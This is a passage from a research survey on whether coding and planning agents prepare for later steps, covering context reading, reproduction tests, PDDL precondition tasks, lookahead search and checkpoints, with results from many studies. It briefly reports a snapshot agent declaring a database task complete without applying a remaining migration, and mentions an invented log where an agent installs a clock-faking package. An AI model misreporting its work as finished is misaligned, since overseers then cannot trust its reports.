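The first figure makes the agent's reading look more wasteful than it was. Later edits had made about 72 percent of the unneeded tokens out of date. When an agent reads a function and then rewrites it, the copy in its context becomes out of date, but the reading has served its purpose. Only about 20 percent of all held tokens were both accurate and unneeded, and some of these may also have helped with an earlier edit.

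The missing tokens are better evidence of a lack of preparation. Yu and colleagues give the example of an agent that rewrites a function for loading settings so that it raises a new kind of error. The agent has never read the function that starts the server, even though that function calls the rewritten one and must now handle the error. An agent that looked ahead might have read the dependent functions before making the edit. Most of the missing code was similarly connected to the code the agent was about to edit, rather than part of it.

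How bad this is depends on what "needed" means, and Yu and colleagues define it in two ways. Sometimes it means the minimum required to finish the task from that point, so the agent still has time to read much of the missing code before using it. Elsewhere it means what the next edit requires. A file that the agent has read for a later edit then counts as unneeded, although reading it early may have been preparation.

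TraceBench also contains some evidence of long delays between fetching information and needing it. Yu and colleagues tested simple rules for shortening the context. One rule, keeping only the latest 40 items, would have discarded 70 percent of the needed tokens in the context but only 58 percent of the unneeded ones. Older material was therefore somewhat more likely than recent material to be needed. This pattern doesn't require foresight, since an agent that starts with the files closest to the request will probably need them throughout the task.

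In another comparison, however, Yu and colleagues had the scaffold replace tool results more than ten turns old with a placeholder. They tested six models on three benchmarks, and no model solved a smaller share of the tasks on any benchmark than it did with its full history. The agent could reopen files, and its own notes stayed in the context. The shorter context may also have made the remaining text easier to use. Early reading may therefore have saved the agent some steps in these tasks while rarely affecting whether it succeeded.

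The StateTape scaffold does some of this preparation for the agent. After each edit, it looks for text that the edit has made false and removes or updates it. It also follows function calls outward from the changed code and adds what the next edit is likely to need. It recovered 68.1 percent of the missing tokens at the TraceBench points. Opus 4.8 solved 30 of the 48 tasks with StateTape and 28 without it. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, but all six models did better with StateTape on all three benchmarks.

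*ContextBench* (2026) measures what agents find over the whole run. Experienced developers marked the code needed to solve each of 1,136 programming tasks, mostly by tracing what the reference fix depends on. The table shows results on 500 of these tasks for four models from 2025, all using the same simple scaffold.

| Model | Needed lines that it retrieved | Retrieved lines that it needed | Retrieval steps per task | Lines per step | Usage drop |
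|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 5.9 | 119 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 14.4 | 30 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 7.6 | 26 | 0.43 |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 22.2 | 12 | 0.44 |

*ContextBench* concludes that models consistently favor finding all the needed code over leaving out irrelevant code. When measured by lines, this is true of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not of the other two models. GPT-5 read in large blocks and found almost twice as much of the needed code as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about 70 percent of the lines it retrieved were unnecessary. If GPT-5 retrieves a line twenty steps before using it, it may have done so only because the line was near other code it was looking for.

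The last column compares the code an agent explored with the code it used. Before submitting its fix, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. All four models found needed code that they then didn't use, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left much more of it unused than the other two. An agent may rely on a line without listing it, but a researcher who finds needed code early in a log still shouldn't assume that the agent used it later.

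Repeated reading also makes the payoff lag harder to measure. Of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found needed code earliest but also returned most often to code it had already seen. If an agent reads a file at step 5, reads it again at step 30 and edits it at step 31, the first reading may have contributed nothing to the edit. Re-running the agent with only the first reading removed could show whether it contributed.

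### Exploring before the first edit

Agents nearly always look at some code before they change any. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this "navigate-before-modify" pattern is correlated with success. The study covered 64,380 runs by 126 combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports. A run had the pattern if the agent explored the code at least once before its first edit.

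The researchers could make the comparison in only 40 of the 126 combinations. Of the seven patterns they studied, this one most often failed to vary, presumably because almost every run explored first. In those 40, the association with success was close to zero (+0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1). It was positive in 26 combinations and negative in 12.

The common pattern of reading code before editing it is almost no evidence of anticipation. It is hard to fix code without looking at it, and some scaffolds require the model to look first. Agentless, for example, has the model narrow the problem down to particular files, functions and lines before prompting it for a fix.

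When an agent explores is more informative than whether it explores. In one group of 25 combinations, where the typical run took 14 turns, 96 percent of the exploring came in the first quarter of the run. In the group with the longest runs, typically 44 turns, the figure was 18 percent, less than the 25 percent expected if the agent explored at a constant rate. These agents seem to fetch much of their information as they go, even though long runs give them the most opportunity to read things in advance.

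Successful runs did not reliably involve more exploration, either. They spent a smaller share of their actions on exploring in 61 combinations and a larger share in 44. Ma and colleagues caution that these are only associations. A hard bug can make an agent both explore more and be more likely to fail, which would hide any benefit of exploring.

In Badertdinov and Golubev's analysis of 143,209 coding runs, raising the reasoning effort of Opus 4.8 from lowest to highest in Claude Code increased the average number of exploring and reading actions from 14.4 to 27.1 per run. This increase made up more than half of the 23 extra actions per run, while how often the model ran tests hardly changed. More reasoning may have led the model to consider what it would need later, or it may have prolonged a routine of searching and reading. The counts are consistent with both explanations. They also cover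 whole runs, so they don't show how much of the extra reading came before the first edit.

These counts come from a program that classifies each action by fixed rules. To check it, Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 actions and used the labels that at least five agreed on. The program matched 82.4 percent of these labels for the type of action and 96.6 percent for the way the agent read a file. Errors at this rate are unlikely to explain a near doubling of exploration, but they could affect small differences between agents. The six models could also share some mistakes. They judged each action separately, so the check doesn't cover the order of actions.

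Scaffolds affect reading as strongly as they affect editing. Opus 4.7 used a purpose-built tool for 5.5 percent of its reads under a generic scaffold and 90.5 percent under Claude Code. Anyone counting early reads therefore has to recognize very different commands as reads.

Even under the same scaffold, agents can differ greatly in how much they read per action. On one task that both models solved in all five attempts, Opus 5 averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.6. In an excerpt from one of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol requested the first 800 lines of a file in a single command near the start. Opus 5 limited a search to 20 lines of output. An agent that reads 800 lines at once will probably use some of them much later, which produces long payoff lags, while one that reads a few lines whenever it needs them will have short lags. A difference in lags between the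 two models may therefore reflect only how much each reads at a time, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol looks further ahead.

### Scanning first in a grid world

In most coding tasks reading takes little effort, so an agent has little reason to be selective. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a game in which getting extra information uses energy. The player moves around a small grid, collects three keys and leaves through a door, but normally sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. It can scan, which widens its view for one step, or take a measurement, which reveals what nearby hidden squares contain. The game also includes hazards, unreliable observations and rules that change during play.

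Five models each played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, then mainly moved around. Qwen3 scanned and measured very little, and spent much of its early energy interacting with squares whose effects it didn't know. It won 2 percent of its games on the smallest grid and none on the larger ones.

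GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early and took the fewest steps in the games it won, averaging 23.2 on the smallest grid compared with 35.1 for GPT-5.2. Gathering information early may have shortened those games, but GPT-5 mini also won fewer games on that grid, 34 percent compared with 48 percent, and the average leaves out the games it lost. If it mostly won the easy games, its wins would have been short even without the early information.

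Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the models build a partial map and then act on it, but the design of the game makes this doubtful for scans. At each step the model receives its current view, its recent actions and a log of recent events that includes only a 3 × 3 view. It must answer with a single action and cannot write notes. Most of what a wide scan reveals is therefore available for only one choice, so a scan mostly informs the next action. A measurement is useful for longer because the squares it reveals stay revealed.

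The models could also have scanned first out of habit, since looking around is a sensible way to begin almost any game. The instructions also encourage scanning by warning the player that it sees only a small area and that the world may change.

One result comes closer to testing lookahead. In a simpler version of the game, the researchers varied the share of hidden squares, and GPT-5 mini's average number of measurements rose steadily from 0 to 2.6 as that share increased. The zero is uninformative because players can measure only in games with hidden squares. The rise shows that GPT-5 mini adjusted its information gathering to the situation, though there were only five games at each setting. But a player that habitually measures whenever it sees a hidden square would behave the same way. To distinguish this habit from lookahead, an experimenter could keep the number of hidden squares in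 view the same and vary whether they lie on the player's route to the door. A player that looks ahead should measure mainly when they do.

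## Setting up the conditions for a later step

Reading a file early supplies information for a later step. An agent can also prepare by changing its environment to meet a later step's preconditions. The agent in the invented log does this when it installs the clock-faking package. Researchers have collected more evidence on another example, a coding agent that writes a test reproducing a bug before it edits the code.

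### What a failing test makes possible

Suppose a user reports that a program gives the wrong weekday for dates in leap years. The agent writes a short script that asks for the weekday of February 29, 2028, runs it and gets the wrong answer. It then edits the program and runs the script again. A right answer is now good evidence that the edit worked, because the same script failed on the old code. If the agent had written the script after the edit, a right answer would be weaker evidence, since the script might have passed on the old code too. The agent could check by temporarily undoing the edit, but writing the script first makes that unnecessary.

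By the strict definition, writing the script has a payoff lag of only one, because the agent runs it at the next step. The dependence that matters for lookahead is between the first run, which fails, and the run after the edit, and many steps of reading and editing may separate the two.

The first run of a reproduction test is also immediately useful. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), these tests help to locate a bug, choose among candidate fixes and check that a fix produces the behavior the user asked for. Locating the bug comes before the edit and the other uses come after it, so writing the test is mainly preparation only if the agent already knows where the bug is.

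Writing a reproduction test is generally good preparation. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes these tests from bug reports, and they consistently helped existing repair programs fix more bugs. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that if an agent misreads the bug report, its test can contain the same mistake as its fix. The wrong fix then passes. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) found cases where a reproduction test led a program to prefer the wrong fix. The Agentless scaffold keeps a test only if it fails on the unedited code. This is a sensible precaution, but a test can also fail because of a typo rather than the reported bug.

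Writing the test first is also a long-established routine among programmers, and several scaffolds instruct the model to do it. An agent could have picked up the step from examples, rewards or its prompt without representing the test run that comes after the edit.

### Eight versions of one plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents behave when their instructions change. It analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold whose standard prompt gives the model a four-phase plan: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. Most of the analysis covers 497 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, which each model attempted under eight versions of the plan.

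| Plan in the prompt | Effect on the number of bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| Standard: navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | – |
| No plan | Fell for all four models |
| Reproduction removed | Fell for all four models |
| Validation removed | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for the DeepSeek models |
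| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reordered: navigate, patch, reproduce, validate | Fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, rose slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose for all four models |

A program assigned each action to a phase. Inspecting files counted as navigation, and editing the application's code counted as patching. Creating and running a new test counted as reproduction before the first edit to that code and as validation afterwards. Running the project's existing tests fell outside the four phases. To check the program, two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand without seeing its labels. Agreement among the three sets of labels was 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

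The rule doesn't require the test to fail, so "reproduction" in these results means any new test before the first edit, whether or not it captured the bug.

When the prompt contained no plan, Devstral-small still went through the same four phases in most runs, so its early test can't have been a response to a plan. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often skipping reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigating to patching. All four used the same scaffold, so the differences come from the models.

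Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote early tests in some runs when only the reproduction phase was removed from the plan, but less consistently than when the whole plan was removed. Apparently, a plan that skips from navigating to patching discourages early tests more than having no plan does. Both models also fixed noticeably fewer bugs, which suggests that the early tests had been helping them. DeepSeek-R1's decline is much harder to interpret. In 349 cases it wrote its tool calls as plain text that the scaffold couldn't execute, so many of its runs failed for a reason unrelated to testing.

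In 96 cases across the four models, however, a model fixed a bug with no plan but not with the standard one. Only 31 of these cases remained after Liu and colleagues repeated the standard runs three times to account for chance. In the logs, they found that the models had written incorrect reproduction tests under the standard plan and then alternated between patch and test without fixing the bug. With no plan, the same models skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of those patches came from memory, because the fixes for these public bugs may have been in the training data.

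### Testing first when told to patch first

In the reordered plan, the agents were to patch the code right after navigating and then write the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 often followed this order, but Devstral-small kept writing its test first.

As evidence of this, Liu and colleagues point to Devstral-small's low order score. The score is the largest share of the plan's phases whose first appearances come in the planned order:

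order score = (length of the longest correctly ordered series of phases) / (number of phases in the plan)

Under the reordered plan, which puts reproduction after patching, Devstral-small scored 0.75 in successful runs and 0.71 in unsuccessful ones. The highest possible score was 0.75, because the labeling rule counts a new test as reproduction only if it comes before the first edit. Even if an agent followed the plan perfectly, the program would label its later test as validation.

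A second score, the share of the plan's phases that appear at all, is better evidence. Devstral-small averaged 0.99 on this score in successful runs. Reproduction can appear only before the first edit, so Devstral-small must have written a new test before editing in well over 90% of those runs, despite the instruction.

This could be a habit, since training may have given Devstral-small a fixed way of handling bug reports that one line in the prompt was too weak to change. It could also be a judgment that the usual order works better. Liu and colleagues favor the second explanation when they discuss the reordered plan, writing that agents override a poor order in favor of one that better supports their problem-solving. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the same models fall back on workflows internalized during training.

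Devstral-small fixed moderately fewer bugs under the reordered plan. This drop can't show that testing first works better, because the model seldom tried the other order. The conflict between its prompt and its usual procedure may have hurt its performance, or the drop may be partly due to chance.

The best way to decide the case would be for a researcher to add a test to the project that already fails because of the bug, and mention it in the bug report. If Devstral-small writes its own test because it expects to need one after the edit, it should now run the supplied test and start editing, since writing and debugging another usually takes several steps. If it is following a fixed routine, it should write another test anyway.

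The agent might write its own test because it distrusts the supplied one. As a control, the researcher could supply a test for an unrelated bug in other runs. An agent that looks ahead should write many more tests in those runs, whereas a fixed routine should produce about the same number in both sets. A more specific habit, such as "write a test if no test fails yet," would also produce this difference. To make that less likely, the researcher could supply the same help in an unfamiliar form, such as a service with an invented name that replays the user's problem on request.

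### Testing only when the bug is hard

GPT-5 mini behaved more flexibly. Under the standard plan, it often skipped reproduction on easier problems and went straight to patching, but it followed the plan more closely on harder ones. One explanation is that it responds to how useful a test would be, which depends on how easily the fix could be wrong. Another is that it reproduces bugs out of habit when it sees signs of difficulty, such as a long report or a problem that involves several files.

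A third explanation involves no preparation. GPT-5 mini may write tests for hard bugs to help it locate the bugs. Liu and colleagues note that the reports for easier problems probably contain everything the agent needs to locate the bug. The agent would then have no immediate use for a test on those problems, and would skip it even if it never considered what happens after the edit.

Varying the same bug report in two ways could help show why GPT-5 mini writes tests. The researcher would name the faulty function in every version, so the agent wouldn't need a test to find the bug. Half of the versions would look hard, with long error messages and mentions of other files, and half would look easy. Half of each group would also include a failing test that the agent could use to check its fix. If GPT-5 mini writes tests to check its fix later, it should write them mainly when none is supplied,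 whether the report looks hard or easy. If signs of difficulty prompt it to write tests, it should write more for the hard-looking reports, even when it already has one. If it writes tests only to find bugs, it should write few in any version.

Results from SWE-bench Pro, whose problems are harder and were chosen partly to reduce overlap with training data, are only weak evidence against sensitivity to need. The agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and checked their patches with the project's existing tests instead. Their average compliance with the plan was 13 percent lower than on SWE-bench Verified. But an agent that looks ahead might reasonably give up on a test that is hard to write, because its expected value is lower. The sample was also very small, because the models solved so few of the 266 Python problems that Liu and colleagues kept only the 31 that at least one model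 had solved with the standard plan.

### Recurring sequences in earlier agents

Bouzenia and Pradel studied 120 older logs from three coding agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They sorted the agents' actions into eight kinds, one of which was writing a test to reproduce the bug, and counted the most common sequences of four actions. In successful runs, the common sequences mixed exploring, explaining, fixing and testing. Unsuccessful runs contained more repetition, such as one attempted fix after another.

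Part of this regularity comes from the scaffolds. RepairAgent has to run tests after every attempted fix, while AutoCodeRover's main procedure has no testing phase. Common sequences are also weak evidence of habit, because an agent that thinks each task through will usually look at code before fixing it too. And a window of four actions can't connect a test with a rerun ten steps later.

Only OpenHands typically wrote reproduction tests. About half of its actions in the first fifth of a run explored or searched the code. In the last fifth, about three quarters of its actions were fixes, reproduction tests and test runs. Some of its "reproduction" tests therefore probably came after the first edit, and Liu and colleagues would have labeled those as validation.

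Bouzenia and Pradel describe a failure that is more informative than the sequences. OpenHands sometimes wrote a reproduction test but never checked whether the test revealed the bug. Unless the test fails before the edit, a pass afterward is much weaker evidence that the edit fixed the bug. An agent that wrote the test to make this comparison would have a strong reason to run it on the old code, whereas an agent that had only learned to imitate the routine could easily skip that step. The omission could also have been a lapse, and Bouzenia and Pradel don't report how often it happened. The models were also much weaker than today's (RepairAgent used GPT-3.5).

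### Preconditions that a program can check

People can disagree about what a step in a coding task requires, but in classical planning the list of possible actions settles this. Researchers usually write that list in a formal language called PDDL. For *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 tasks in PDDL, ten of which have no solution. The models saw only ordinary English descriptions of the tasks, while a program checked every action they chose against the hidden PDDL version.

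The tasks covered five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning patients to hospital beds and distributing traffic among servers. In the offline setting, a model read the full description and wrote a complete plan. In the online setting, an agent chose one action at a time. It could take epistemic actions, which only gather information, or ontic actions, which change the situation. An ontic action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the run. The researchers tried six ways of prompting offline and three agent designs online, for 1,800 runs in all.

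One of their logs contains a small example of preparation. GPT-4o had to move three units of traffic to server 1 and switch off server 2. Each server was handling one unit, and the third unit was unassigned. The rules forbid switching off a server that still has traffic. After three epistemic actions, GPT-4o removed the unit from server 2, assigned it to server 1, assigned the third unit to server 1 and switched off server 2.

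The switch-off depends on removing the unit three steps earlier, which lowers server 2's load to the required zero. Before its first move, GPT-4o wrote that the moves would allow it to power off the server. But the task required that unit to end up on server 1 anyway, so the agent would have emptied server 2 even if it had never considered the switch-off. A better test of lookahead would be to let the unit end up anywhere and compare runs that require the switch-off with runs that don't. An agent that looks ahead should empty the server only when the switch-off is required.

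The table shows each model's best results on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Best offline result | Best online result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% |

The online results are surprisingly poor, because an online agent can always do what an offline planner does by requesting the whole task description, working out a complete plan and then carrying it out one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this and note that the agents had enough steps to do it. They attribute the shortfall to the agents, and suggest that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan. Violated preconditions accounted for 84 percent of the failed online runs on solvable tasks.

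This is fairly good evidence that these agents often failed to set up the conditions for their own later steps, but weaker evidence about why. An agent can violate a precondition because it never considered what the action requires, or because it considered the requirement and wrongly believed it had been met. In the second case, the agent may have looked ahead but been mistaken about the current state.

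Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also report that agents queried the current state before only 7.3 percent of their ontic actions. Nothing in these tasks changes except through the agent's own actions, so one query at the start is enough for an agent that keeps track of what it has done. GPT-4o queried the state before only one of its four ontic actions in the server task, and its plan was as short as possible. More worrying, in 58 percent of the runs with any ontic action, the agent never queried the state at all. That query is one of the four calls an agent needs to recover everything that the offline planners read in their descriptions. The agents could easily have made it, and they had been advised to do so when unsure.

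The models in this study are old, and it excluded models trained for long reasoning. Newer models plan much better. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on 360 new PDDL tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive when the names of objects and actions were replaced with meaningless ones, so it can't have relied only on familiar scenarios involving trucks and packages. On an older set of planning problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports average success rates of about 97 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 77 percent for GPT-5 mini without outside help.

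In a valid plan, every action comes after the actions that make it possible, so these results are strong evidence that current models can take later requirements into account when someone asks them for a whole plan. They don't show that models do this when choosing one action at a time in a long coding task. The older models did much worse when they had to act than when they only had to plan, and newer models may have a similar gap.

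### Whether gains from added search show a lack of lookahead

Another argument is meant to show directly that agents don't look ahead. Its premise is that if adding explicit lookahead to an agent makes it perform much better, the agent can't have been looking ahead before. The main experimental support comes from Wang and colleagues, who also proved that a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case.

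FLARE is a planning procedure that simulates what might follow before it chooses each action. It proposes a limited set of options and simulates 16 possible continuations, each up to three steps long. A language model compares the continuations and scores them. FLARE credits each score to the earlier actions that led to it, then takes the first action with the best average score. After that action, it discards the rest of the plan and plans again from the new situation.

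On three sets of questions that require following links through a graph of facts, FLARE was more accurate than agents that took the best-looking link at each step. It raised average accuracy from 59.8 to 71.8 percent on the first set, from 78.2 to 89.9 on the second and from 76.5 to 87.8 on the third. Across the three sets, FLARE fell into a myopic trap at the first step 17.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent for the other agents.

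The trap rates show less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues count a link as a trap only if it ranks near the top by its immediate score, and the step-by-step agent chooses by that same score. It was therefore bound to fall into many traps. They designed this agent to be greedy, rather than discovering greedy choice in models that are free to think for as long as they like before acting. Their experiments are good evidence that greedy choice works badly on these questions, but they don't show whether ordinary agents choose greedily, which is the point in dispute.

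FLARE's gains show that the agents' own lookahead, if they had any, left a lot of room for improvement. They don't show whether the agents had none or too little. A strong chess player who already thinks ahead also plays better with a computer that searches ten moves further, because her own lookahead is shorter or less accurate than the computer's.

The inference would also give odd results elsewhere. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that generates several short continuations of a plan, scores them and keeps the best. It used about 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan, and success fell for three of the four models. GPT-4o dropped from 57.5 to 42.5 percent. If gains from added search showed that a model doesn't look ahead, losses from added search ought to suggest that it does. A more natural explanation is that the added search was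 bad. (None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.)

Wang and colleagues' own results in ALFWorld, a simulated household, weaken the argument further. An ordinary ReAct agent completed 61.3 percent of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 percent. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting and had no added search, completed 77.4 percent. On the 200 tasks tested, the difference between the last two is less than one task. Training apparently gave that agent most of what FLARE provides. The agent may have learned to look ahead in its reasoning, and Wang and colleagues credit it with partial lookahead, but it may equally have learned habits that work well in household tasks.

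To show that an agent doesn't look ahead, a researcher would have to change the later consequences of its options without changing how promising they look at first. In the graph of facts, for example, two links could look equally promising when only one leads to the answer. The researcher could swap their destinations in half of the runs. The agent would need a way to find out where each link leads, such as a map in its prompt. If a separate copy of the agent can read the map correctly when asked, but the agent's first choice stays the same after the swap, the agent is probably not using the map's information about later steps.

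## Saving state before a risky change

The agent in the invented log copies the settings file before rewriting it. This counts as preparation even though the agent never opens the copy. Agents can also save state in other ways, some of which involve no decision by the model.

| Form | What it preserves | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| File copy | One file or folder | The model |
| Commit | A version of the files that a version-control program tracks | The model, or a user who asks for it |
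| Stash | Uncommitted edits, which the command sets aside | The model |
| Dry run | Nothing, but it previews what a command would change | The model |
| Environment snapshot | Files, installed packages, databases and sometimes running programs | The scaffold |
| Note | Information that may drop out of the context | The model or the scaffold |

### Automatic checkpoints

Many coding products save checkpoints without any action by the model. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation, but it tracks only changes made with its file-editing tools, so the user can't rewind changes the agent made with shell commands. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI can save the whole project to a separate Git repository when the user approves a tool that modifies files. Replit's checkpoints include the database, according to its *Checkpoints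 and Rollbacks*, but a rollback doesn't restore the database unless the user asks for that.

Claude Code's automatic checkpoints cover changes an agent makes with the editing tool but not changes it makes with shell commands, so the agent has more reason to copy a file before changing it with a shell command. A researcher could use this difference to test for lookahead. If the agent makes copies because it expects to need them later, it should make more of them before shell commands. The researcher would first have to tell the agent what the checkpoints cover, since it may not know.

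Even a stash may have been created by the editor rather than the model. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In a thread on its forum titled *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user reported that uncommitted changes had vanished during an agent session. The reply attributed this to an apparent bug in which the editor itself had run the Git commands.

### When a backup is worth making

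A backup is worth making if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the change does damage, L is the cost of the loss and c is the cost of saving. This simple version assumes that the agent has no other way to recover and that restoring the copy takes no time. More generally, the agent should compare the cost of recovering without the copy, L₀, with the cost of recovering with it, L₁:

p × (L₀ − L₁) > c

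Suppose an agent is about to run a script that rewrites customer records and has a 5 percent chance of corrupting them. Rebuilding the records by hand would take 120 minutes. Exporting them first takes 3 minutes, and restoring the export would take 5. The export reduces the expected repair time by 0.05 × (120 − 5) = 5.75 minutes, which is more than the 3 minutes it takes, so it is worth making.

Now suppose the company also backs up its database every night, and recovering from that backup would take 30 minutes, including redoing the day's changes. The export would then save only 0.05 × (30 − 5) = 1.25 minutes on average, less than the 3 minutes it takes to make. This is why the agent in the earlier two-by-two example had less reason to copy files when the project had version control.

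But the nightly backup may not work. If there is an even chance that it is unusable, recovering without the export takes an expected 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 120 = 75 minutes, and the export is again worth making because it saves an expected 3.5 minutes. With these numbers, the agent should skip the export only if it is at least 61 percent confident that the nightly backup works. An agent that makes a seemingly redundant copy may therefore have looked ahead and distrusted the existing one.

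Nous Research weighed similar drawbacks when it turned automatic checkpoints off by default in its Hermes Agent, even though a single rollback could save a week of work. Its *Checkpoints and /rollback* gives two reasons: most users never roll back, and the stored checkpoints take up more and more space.

Restoring a saved copy can also do damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes tests in which an agent's edit went through, the experimenters added a later edit by someone else, and they then restored the whole file from a saved copy. The restoration erased the later edit in all eight tests. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later one in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. Similarly, in Git, after another contributor had added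 a commit, the usual undo command removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a shared project, L₁ therefore includes the risk to other people's work.

### What a checkpoint saves

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, measured how much time checkpoints save when something goes wrong. They define the advantage of a checkpoint at state s as

A(s) = J(s, skip) − J(s, save)

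where J is the expected future cost, including the cost of making the checkpoint. To estimate it, they took a coding agent to the same point of failure in two matched runs. In one run it recovered from the new checkpoint, and in the other from whatever was available without it. Both runs continued until the fix passed hidden tests or the agent used up its budget for recovery.

The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex, working on 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Akewar and Ranjan ran 106 recoveries and based their main results on the 10 tasks where recovery led to a correct fix.

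| | Recovery with the checkpoint | Recovery without it | Net saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 100.8 s | 200.8 s | 100.0 s | 72.4 to 131.1 s |
| Second checkpoint, one step later | 100.6 s | 99.5 s | −1.1 s | −9.5 to 8.4 s |

The second checkpoint preserved 41.8 more seconds of work than the first, but restoring from it didn't make recovery measurably faster. Akewar and Ranjan explain that a recovering agent works the solution out again rather than replaying its lost steps, so redoing the work may take more or less time than it did originally.

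These savings assume that a failure occurs, so they have to be multiplied by its probability. Making a checkpoint took 4.41 seconds on average, so the first one saved about 104.4 seconds before subtracting that time. It was worth making if the chance of failure was above 4.41/104.4, or about 4 percent. The second saved only about 3.3 seconds before the same subtraction, so by these estimates it wasn't worth making even if failure was certain.

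The runs had only three or four large steps, and the first contained 73.9 percent of the work. A second checkpoint might be much more valuable in a job with several long stages. The first checkpoint always came right after most of the work, so the experiment can't show whether it was valuable for that reason or because it was first.

The agent also rated the importance of each step. For first checkpoints, these ratings correlated at −0.58 with the time saved, while the number of tool calls correlated with it at +0.85. This is weak evidence that the agent couldn't tell which states were worth saving, because there were only ten tasks, the negative correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.082), and nobody had asked the agent to consider recovery when it rated the steps.

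### Restoring a whole machine

A checkpoint may save more than files. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) took snapshots of an agent's whole machine, including its databases and running services. When a run failed, they restored a promising snapshot and let a fresh agent continue from there. They compared this with restarting from the beginning, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a limit of one million tokens for each method.

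Starting from scratch solved the task in 17 of 25 cases, while restoring a snapshot solved it in 6. The snapshots preserved mistakes along with progress, and the new agent often kept editing around a bad decision instead of reconsidering it. It also had to work out what the previous agent had been doing. In one case, an agent working from a snapshot used about 190,000 tokens, whereas a successful fresh attempt used about 90,000.

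The result was very different on a task that Graviet and Shah built around a database stored outside the project's Git repository. All attempts had 200,000 tokens left. Agents that started from a full snapshot succeeded in four of five attempts. Agents that started from scratch, or with only the saved code changes, failed in all five. The one snapshot agent that failed had the database but declared the task complete without applying a remaining migration.

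Graviet works for Daytona, which makes the sandboxes. This is little reason to doubt the first result, which is unfavorable to snapshots, but the database task was designed to need what a snapshot preserves. The task still illustrates a mistake that agents can make. An agent may commit its code before a risky database change, but the commit won't restore the database if the change breaks it. What an agent chooses to save is therefore better evidence of lookahead than whether it makes a commit.

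### Overwriting a correct fix

An agent may also need to save a good result before trying to improve it. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which coding agents reached the right code and then overwrote or repeatedly reworked it. They examined 914 failed runs under the SWE-agent scaffold in which the agent edited the right functions but submitted a wrong fix. In 97 of these runs, one edit closely resembled the reference fix, but a later edit, typically six steps afterward, spoiled it.

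Word overlap is a loose measure of correctness, so Kim and colleagues compared the earlier edits with the reference fixes piece by piece. Five matched exactly apart from spacing, 25 nearly matched, 66 matched in part and one was different. The researchers submitted the five exact matches to the official tests and all passed, so those agents had written a correct fix and then lost it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that saving edits that pass the tests would have recovered all five, but this would have worked only if something had identified the right edit. They found these edits by comparing them with the reference fix, which an agent doesn't have, and the official tests that confirmed them are normally hidden from it too. The project's existing tests may not help, because they often pass on the buggy code as well. Kim and colleagues didn't re-run the agents with checkpoints, so the experiment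 doesn't show how often an agent with every version saved would have gone back to the right one.

These failures are therefore poor evidence that the agents didn't look ahead. An agent that believes its current fix is wrong has little reason to save it. Runs in which the agent's own test had just passed, and it then rewrote the code without saving the working version, would be more informative.

### Reports of lost work

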